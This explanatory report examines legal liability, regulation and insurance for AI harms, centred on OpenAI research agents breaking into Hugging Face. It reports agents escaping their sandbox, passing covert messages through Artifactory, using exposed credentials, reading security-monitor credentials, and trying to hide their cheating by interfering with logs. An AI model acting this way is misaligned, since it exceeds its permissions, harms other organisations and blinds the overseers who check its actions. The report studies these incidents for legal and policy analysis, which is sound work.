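- Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
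- Evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access".
- Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet set safety standards before making their models more capable.

The first three would fill gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed. An assessment before internal use would have covered OpenAI's research model. An evaluator inside the company might have connected the warnings that different teams saw in May, June and July, if staff had shared them. The plan would also require companies to disclose serious incidents publicly but let them limit sensitive details to evaluators or regulators, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary.

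David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, since at least October 2025. In August 2026, before Amodei published the five principles, Sacks compared federal testing to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that he also made the accusation of capture about the November plan.

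Sacks argues that lawsuits and customers already give developers enough reason to be careful. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But the threat of lawsuits already existed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

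The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would suppress new competitors. The danger is real because a $5 million audit would ruin a start-up but barely affect Anthropic. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, as New York does. It is also hard to see why a company bent on protecting its lead would propose a waiting period for only the most powerful models, since that could let competitors catch up.

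The charge of capture fits SB 3444 at least as well, since OpenAI supported the bill, which would have reduced the company's own liability. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A company's motives are a good reason to examine its proposals closely, but a rule that suits Anthropic could still make a disaster less likely.

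### What an outside evaluator can check

Much of the argument about capture concerns METR, one of the two organisations that examined the Hugging Face break-in. The American Conservative says that METR gets some of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR said its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"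 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR could check some things that the public could not. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, after studying internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

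Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also couldn't establish that the models were safe. Evaluators can measure how quickly a model completes a task, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would misbehave in a situation the tests didn't include.

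METR criticised Anthropic on important points in these reviews, which counts against the claim that it simply serves the company. The reviews also show how little an evaluator can do without legal powers, since METR can only publish its opinion. Under Amodei's plan, the government could act on such an opinion by blocking the model.

### Will a federal law replace the state rules?

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because such development crosses state borders and affects national security. The request had no legal force, as PPC Land noted, and Congress has not passed such a law. New York was already registering developers in November for duties that begin in January.

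Several federal bills would also impose duties on AI developers. The Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators from both parties have discussed a power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

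The right to challenge a decision in court would matter. A law with a defined procedure could restrain the government as well as the companies. According to the same article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign users of two models on national-security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation.

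Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects a strong AI law to be hard to pass. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a united Democratic party would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports to Congress, have a better chance.

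## Can a claimant prove who caused the harm and who was at fault?

Until Congress acts, an American business harmed by an AI agent has to rely mainly on ordinary lawsuits. To win a negligence suit, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, that the defendant breached this duty by being careless, that the carelessness caused harm, and that the harm led to a loss a court can compensate. The claimant has to show that each of these is more likely than not to be true.

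Hugging Face has not sued. If it did, it would probably sue in California, where OpenAI is based, and it would have far more evidence than most victims of an AI system could expect.

### Did OpenAI owe Hugging Face a duty?

California law generally requires everyone to take ordinary care not to injure others. Testing how well AI models can hack creates an obvious risk for other businesses, so a court would probably find that OpenAI owed them some duty.

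It is less clear which losses that duty covers. Courts are wary of negligence claims for purely financial losses, because a single accident can cost thousands of businesses a little revenue. In 2015, a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses sued over lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not recover these losses in negligence, because the gas had not damaged their property.

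OpenAI could argue that its agents did not physically damage anything either. Hugging Face could answer that the agents took control of its machines, some of which it had to rebuild, so its loss was more like a burglary than a drop in trade. Hugging Face probably has the better argument. But if the break-in had taken Hugging Face's website offline for a week, a start-up that relied on the site might not have been able to recover compensation for its lost sales.

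### Was OpenAI careless?

Hugging Face has strong evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7 despite the warning signs its staff had seen since May, and the agents reached the internet the next day.

An earlier incident described in the technical report would also help Hugging Face. On May 26, about six weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents were working on an unrelated task when they found login tokens that six Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The agents used the tokens to create a repository on the site and run a small program there. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack. A court would still want to know when anyone at OpenAI found out about it, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known at the time.

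The staff who investigated the June 27 alert worked out that agents were leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and were using it to reach other parts of the network. The people on call had this information when they advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI could reply that it did react in July. It took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points it had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the program. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. That would be a good defence for most companies, but it is weaker for one that was testing its models' ability to find unknown flaws.

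Hugging Face would also have to name a reasonable precaution that OpenAI failed to take. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software used in its public products could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. OpenAI can argue that this would have defeated the purpose of measuring the models' full ability. But it also found that its automatic reviewer of agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Using the reviewer only to alert staff, without blocking any actions, would presumably have left the test scores unchanged.

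Hugging Face could use OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and decided, but probably not the list of controls OpenAI introduced afterwards. American courts generally do not let a claimant prove carelessness by pointing to later repairs, because that would discourage companies from making them.

OpenAI could point out that other developers had the same problem. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia to spend billions on Hugging Face*. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but courts can find that a whole industry has been careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

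The other developers' incidents could make it harder for a claimant to rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, which courts sometimes allow. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may infer that somebody in the warehouse was careless without hearing exactly what went wrong. Someone attacked by an AI agent could similarly argue that agents do not escape from closed tests unless the developer was careless. That inference fails if agents also escape from careful developers, and nobody yet knows how often that happens. Hugging Face could do without the inference because OpenAI has published so much, but a victim of a more secretive developer might need it.

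### Did the carelessness cause the break-in?

Hugging Face could easily prove whose agents broke in, because OpenAI has admitted it. The two companies' records also match. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and its own investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

Hugging Face would also have to show that the harm would not have happened without a particular careless act. If OpenAI was careless to resume testing on July 7, the connection is direct, because the agents would not otherwise have been running on July 8. But OpenAI had just fixed the flaws it knew about, so a jury might think the decision was reasonable. Failing to pass on the warning from May is easier to criticise but harder to connect to an escape through a different flaw six weeks later. Hugging Face's best approach may be to combine the two, by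 arguing that the leaders who dealt with the July outage would not have resumed testing if they had known that agents were communicating across separate tasks.

OpenAI could also argue that others share the fault. Some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that a Modal customer had let anyone on the internet run code through an unprotected service, which the agents then used. The agents also exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. California reduces a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault, so if Hugging Face lost $10 million and a jury found it 15 percent at fault, it would receive $8.5 million. AB 316 bars OpenAI from defending itself by blaming the agents.

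### Who has the records?

Outsiders would know much less about the break-in without OpenAI's cooperation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law on frontier AI did not require the company to report it. A claimant can demand internal records through discovery, but generally only after filing a suit plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

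The agents may also interfere with the records. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by trying to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not alter the logs its monitors ultimately see. But the agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If agents erased the evidence, the victim might be unable to prove a good case, and the developer might be unable to prove that it had been careful.

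### What did Hugging Face lose?

Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses from the break-in. It could claim the cost of rebuilding machines, replacing credentials and hiring specialists, if it kept good records. It would be very hard to prove that the break-in also lowered the company's value. Investors valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023, and in September 2026, two months after the break-in, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for it, according to KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B*. The price might have been higher without the break-in.

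According to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by Politico, Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing as compensation and said that Hugging Face did not have the time or resources for a legal fight. His request does not show a court how much the company lost.

Nvidia can afford a lawsuit, but it has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. KSL reports that Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the lease of an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. Because Nvidia could lose billions if OpenAI fails, it has little reason to sue over repair bills. This claim may therefore never reach court, even though the evidence of carelessness is unusually good.

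### Was the break-in a crime?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information or cause damage. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) says that under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be prepared to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening.

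Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that if the published accounts said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession. But LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that a company is liable for its employees' wrongs only if an employee has committed one. An AI agent has no legal duties, so in law it has committed no wrong for which OpenAI could be liable.

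Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He was also unsure that amending it would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed either. He told AFP, in the Straits Times article, that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur" when it built or prompted the system. Recklessness usually requires less than that, but a prosecutor would probably still have to find someone at OpenAI who understood the risk and went ahead.

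Calo also pointed out that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that later defendants would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, went further and told Johnson that once such attacks have happened several times, a developer can no longer say it did not know. Calo's point should help future claimants in negligence suits. Kajunju's argument is harder to apply to criminal charges, because a company can know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without intending any particular break-in. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, but courts don't treat those deaths as intentional.

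The Act also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. Their losses can include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring their systems, which would help Hugging Face. But the company would have to prove that the access was intentional, and the Act rules out civil suits over negligently designed software.

Ohm told senators that state negligence and product liability law could still apply, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers against unfair and deceptive practices, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also asked Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, a rule that probably would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

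### A lawsuit by someone who was not hacked

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the break-in, even though the agents had not attacked LASST. It used California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a private party to sue over a business practice that breaks another law, in this case California's hacking statute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. LASST does not ask for damages, which private parties cannot win under the Unfair Competition Law.

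A private party must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the break-in. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI could reply that LASST chose to get involved, whereas the doctors' association was helping its own members.

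LASST does not have to quantify Hugging Face's losses, but it still has to deal with intent. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). In a patent case, the US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The staff who let the test continue in June may have misjudged the danger, but nothing published so far shows that they were avoiding the truth. Internal messages might show otherwise if the case reaches discovery.

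OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's own suit, filed in November, has a clear advantage over LASST's because the state does not have to show that it lost money or property.

### Asking a court to act before the next harm

Four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12. They are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen described the suit as an attempt to stop the development of advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

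The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court issue an order against anyone who engages in an unlawful or unfair practice or "proposes to engage" in one. They therefore do not need to wait for a catastrophe. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites several recent incidents, including an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian health database. It also quotes the companies' own warnings about AI.

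In this suit, the nonprofits don't have to prove who caused a past loss, but they do have to persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair and that a court order is the right remedy. The incidents they cite are mostly minor compared with what they want the court to do. An order against hacking other people's computers would be fairly easy to define, while an order to stop developing advanced AI would require a judge to decide which research is too dangerous. A judge may well think Congress should make that decision.

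The Australian incident shows why some people do not want to wait for victims to bring claims. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, so it could not have sued before then. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". With so little direct harm, a claim for damages would probably have been worth little. OpenAI apologised, and the government began planning tighter rules.

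### What courts have decided so far

Most of the lawsuits against AI developers concern chatbots and not agents. News reports often make these cases sound further along than they are.

| Case | What it is about | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | A teenager's suicide | The judge let most claims proceed, then the parties settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) | A teenager's suicide | Allegations |
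| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman (June 2026) | ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Allegations |
| LASST v. OpenAI (September 2026) | The Hugging Face break-in | Allegations |
| Eight states v. OpenAI (October 2026) | ChatGPT's safety and marketing | Allegations |
| Four nonprofits v. five AI companies (November 2026) | Development of advanced AI | Allegations |
| California v. OpenAI (November 2026) | The Hugging Face break-in | Allegations |

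Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of supplying technology for the app.

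At this stage a judge assumes the claimant's version of the facts is true and asks only whether the law would provide a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death or whether anyone had been careless. In January 2026 Garcia and other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered either question in her case.

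Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They say ChatGPT encouraged him and brought up suicide 1,275 times in their conversations. OpenAI blames his misuse of the product. It says that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The California courts have since coordinated the case with similar suits under a single judge.

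The Raines already have the conversations, so they don't depend on OpenAI to learn what the chatbot wrote. They may still find it hard to prove what would have happened without the chatbot. In the Hugging Face case, nobody disputes that the agents did the damage, but fault is harder to prove because only OpenAI knows exactly what its staff knew.

Florida's suit has ten counts, including negligence, fraud and strict product liability, a claim traditionally used for physical goods, according to The National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The state says that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings while OpenAI advertised it as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). In September, Florida's attorney general asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

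Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, as does an anonymous woman in a private suit (Edelson PC, *Complaint*, 2026). Executives are not usually liable just because they run a company that caused harm. Florida will probably have to prove what Altman himself did or approved, which is harder than proving that someone at OpenAI was careless.

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". States can often win penalties for misleading marketing without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so a win here might not settle causation.

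No American jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused someone's death, or whether a developer was at fault for an attack by its AI agents. The closest verdict involves a car. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages.

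Tesla said it did not have some of the data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims later recovered it from the car's computer. If the only copy had been on Tesla's servers, the expert would have needed the company's help to recover it. The case shows that a jury can divide fault between a person and the maker of an automated system, and that much may depend on a record the company says it cannot find.

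### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union has decided to make some of these cases easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

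A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Suppose a man falls ill after following the advice of an AI health app. If he shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume the app was defective if the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, if the app broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

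Some AI systems may be too complicated for the victim to understand even with the developer's records. If this makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect, or its connection with his illness, is likely, and the court will then presume it. This matters more in Europe than it would in the United States, because judges in some European countries normally require much stronger proof. In Germany, for example, a judge generally has to be fully convinced of a fact.

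The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country concerned has removed that defence. AI developers may use this defence often, since nobody has a reliable way to find every dangerous behaviour in a model.

The directive would not help a company in Hugging Face's position because only individuals can claim, the rules do not cover property or data used solely for business, and OpenAI never put its research model on the market. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped. It would have applied to negligence claims under national law, including claims by businesses. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a company's failure to take care had caused the AI's harmful output.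 The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The case that would settle it

The best evidence about whether claimants can prove these cases would be a lawsuit in which a developer disputes both cause and fault, has to hand over its internal records, and takes the case to judgment. Even a large settlement would not provide this evidence, because no court would have to decide who was right. An appeal would be especially useful because judges explain their decisions, which juries seldom do.

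If a claimant with good lawyers and full access to the records still could not prove what went wrong, the case for strict liability would be much stronger. A win would give people who think existing law is enough their first real example of a court holding an AI developer at fault for what its agents did. The lawsuit would be a better test if the victim had less information than Hugging Face because the developer had published nothing.

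## Could anyone pay for a catastrophe?

If Hugging Face did win a lawsuit, OpenAI could easily pay. But a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might bankrupt almost any AI developer.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed why such a company has too little reason to be careful.

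Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its models have a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $3 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. This would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year, so society would benefit. But the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so the precaution would save it just $0.5 billion a year in expected damages, and the developer declines. It would need more than $600 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

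This assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the developer could escape liability by taking the precaution, if courts considered it reasonable, and so save the whole $1 billion a year it would otherwise expect to pay. That saving is still too small, but it is twice as large as under strict liability. Shavell found that negligence generally has this advantage when defendants can't pay in full. People who want strict liability for AI catastrophes therefore need a way to ensure that developers can pay.

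The $100 billion in the example is close to what a leading developer has. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to its share prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In November it raised more than $107 billion through a share offering and private placement that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Victims might have to share that money, because Anthropic has promised to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and in a bankruptcy the cloud companies would probably file claims too.

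Shareholders have more to lose than the company's cash. If a disaster would make their $1.5 trillion stake worthless, halving the disaster's probability is worth $7.5 billion a year to them, which is more than the $3 billion precaution costs. Victims couldn't collect that $1.5 trillion, because most of it is the value of future profits and would vanish with the company, but the fear of losing it should still make the owners more careful.

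The owners could also lose the company if a competitor drove it out of business. If the precaution delayed a new model and raised the yearly chance of that by one percentage point, the delay would cost shareholders $15 billion a year on average. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an economic model in which companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits take even less care than Shavell's argument predicts, while companies that mainly fear ruinous damages may take more care than society needs.

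### What compulsory insurance would change

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance. The developer in the example would be paying to protect strangers from a loss it would otherwise never have to cover. Governments can require it to buy insurance anyway, as most do with drivers.

If an insurer covered the whole $1 trillion and charged exactly the expected loss, the premium would be $10 billion a year without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The developer would spend $3 billion to save $5 billion. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place and adjusts the premium accordingly. With a flat premium, the precaution would save the developer nothing, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

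The table shows what the developer would expect to pay each year in premiums and damages, excluding the cost of the precaution.

| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With it | Would the developer spend $3 billion on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Full cover, premium based on risk | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | $10 billion | $10 billion | No |
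| Cover capped at $20 billion, premium based on risk | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | No |

In the last row, the victims could collect $20 billion from the insurer and $100 billion from the developer. Everyone else would bear the remaining $880 billion. The precaution would become worthwhile for the developer only if the cover exceeded $500 billion.

A catastrophe could cost far more than any company can insure against. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion of liability and property cover, even across several policies. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

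Some developers might not be able to afford even the lower premium of $5 billion, and Weil would see that as a useful check on dangerous products.

### How much cover exists

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for "the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", according to the National Law Review. Companies routinely list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned, but people who sell insurance give a similar account.

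George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He said this in October 2026 in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million.

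In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which summarises a Financial Times report, adds that OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company that it would own, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek account of the same report. A captive can help a company budget for claims, but it would not add to the money available to victims of a catastrophe unless it bought cover from outside insurers.

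OpenAI's $300 million of insurance would probably be more than enough for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if the policy applied. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* explains that insurers wrote today's policies without fully autonomous systems in mind, so it is far from clear that an agent's own actions count as an insured event. The same problem arose in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production databases of the company PocketOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but this agent was using valid credentials.

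Other insurers are removing the doubt by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording appears in many American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it, and AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

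Most of these exclusions affect ordinary businesses that use AI. A small company without cover is more likely to go bankrupt after its AI agent causes harm, which gives victims another reason to pursue the developer.

Insurers worry more about thousands of claims with the same cause than about one huge claim. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely owe more than $130 million. But if all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry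 could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not this kind of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI risks, estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause around $100 billion in direct damage and that wider economic losses could reach trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The start-up would benefit if more companies feared such a catastrophe, and nobody has the loss records to check its estimate. Even $100 billion would be five times as much insurance as any single company appears to have.

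### When insurers make companies safer

Insurers that can't pay for a whole catastrophe might still help to prevent one, since they can inspect a company, set conditions and refuse to cover it. Cristian Trout, the author of *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although other organisations funded this research. He starts from the fact that insurance also tends to make people less careful, a problem that economists call moral hazard. Insurers reduce harm only when their efforts outweigh this effect, and Trout finds that they are most likely to succeed under the following conditions:

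- The harm is rare and very large, and it falls on outsiders. Customers can take their business elsewhere if a product keeps hurting them, but outsiders have no such power.
- A few companies hold large policies. An insurer that could lose $500 million on one customer will spend more on inspecting it than on inspecting any of a thousand small ones.
- The insurer specialises in one industry. The best examples are mutuals, which are insurers owned by their own policyholders.
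- The insurer has little competition. Otherwise rivals can copy the results of its safety research without paying for it.
- Liability is clear and strict. If victims have to prove carelessness, an insurer may find it cheaper to help the company hide evidence than to help it prevent accidents. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hire lawyers who bury damaging information.

Some of the best evidence comes from environmental damage, because small companies can pollute land that they could never afford to clean up. Trout cites the economist Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas producers in Texas. When the state made them buy bonds to guarantee their clean-up costs, some of the smallest producers with the worst environmental records left the business, and pollution fell among those that stayed.

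Another study that he cites, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, comes close to testing the difference between flat and risk-based premiums. Michigan used to pay for leaks from underground fuel tanks through a public fund that took little account of how risky each tank was. When the state closed the fund to new claims, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for old or badly built tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent. But insurers can check a fuel tank's age and wall thickness, while nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster.

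Insurance can also make matters worse. Trout cites a study of Chinese companies in which environmental insurance was followed by an increase in frequent, less severe pollution. This fits his view that insurers do the most good when the possible losses are large enough to frighten them.

Trout concluded, to his surprise, that the judgment-proof problem is probably not the main reason the largest AI developers would take too little care. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion bill. He thought Anthropic might not, but that was before its recent growth. He is more worried about the race for market share and about founders who underestimate unlikely dangers. His conclusion doesn't contradict Shavell's argument, because the $20 billion figure is the most he thought insurers could cover, not the cost of the worst disaster. A large enough loss would still make any of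 these companies judgment-proof.

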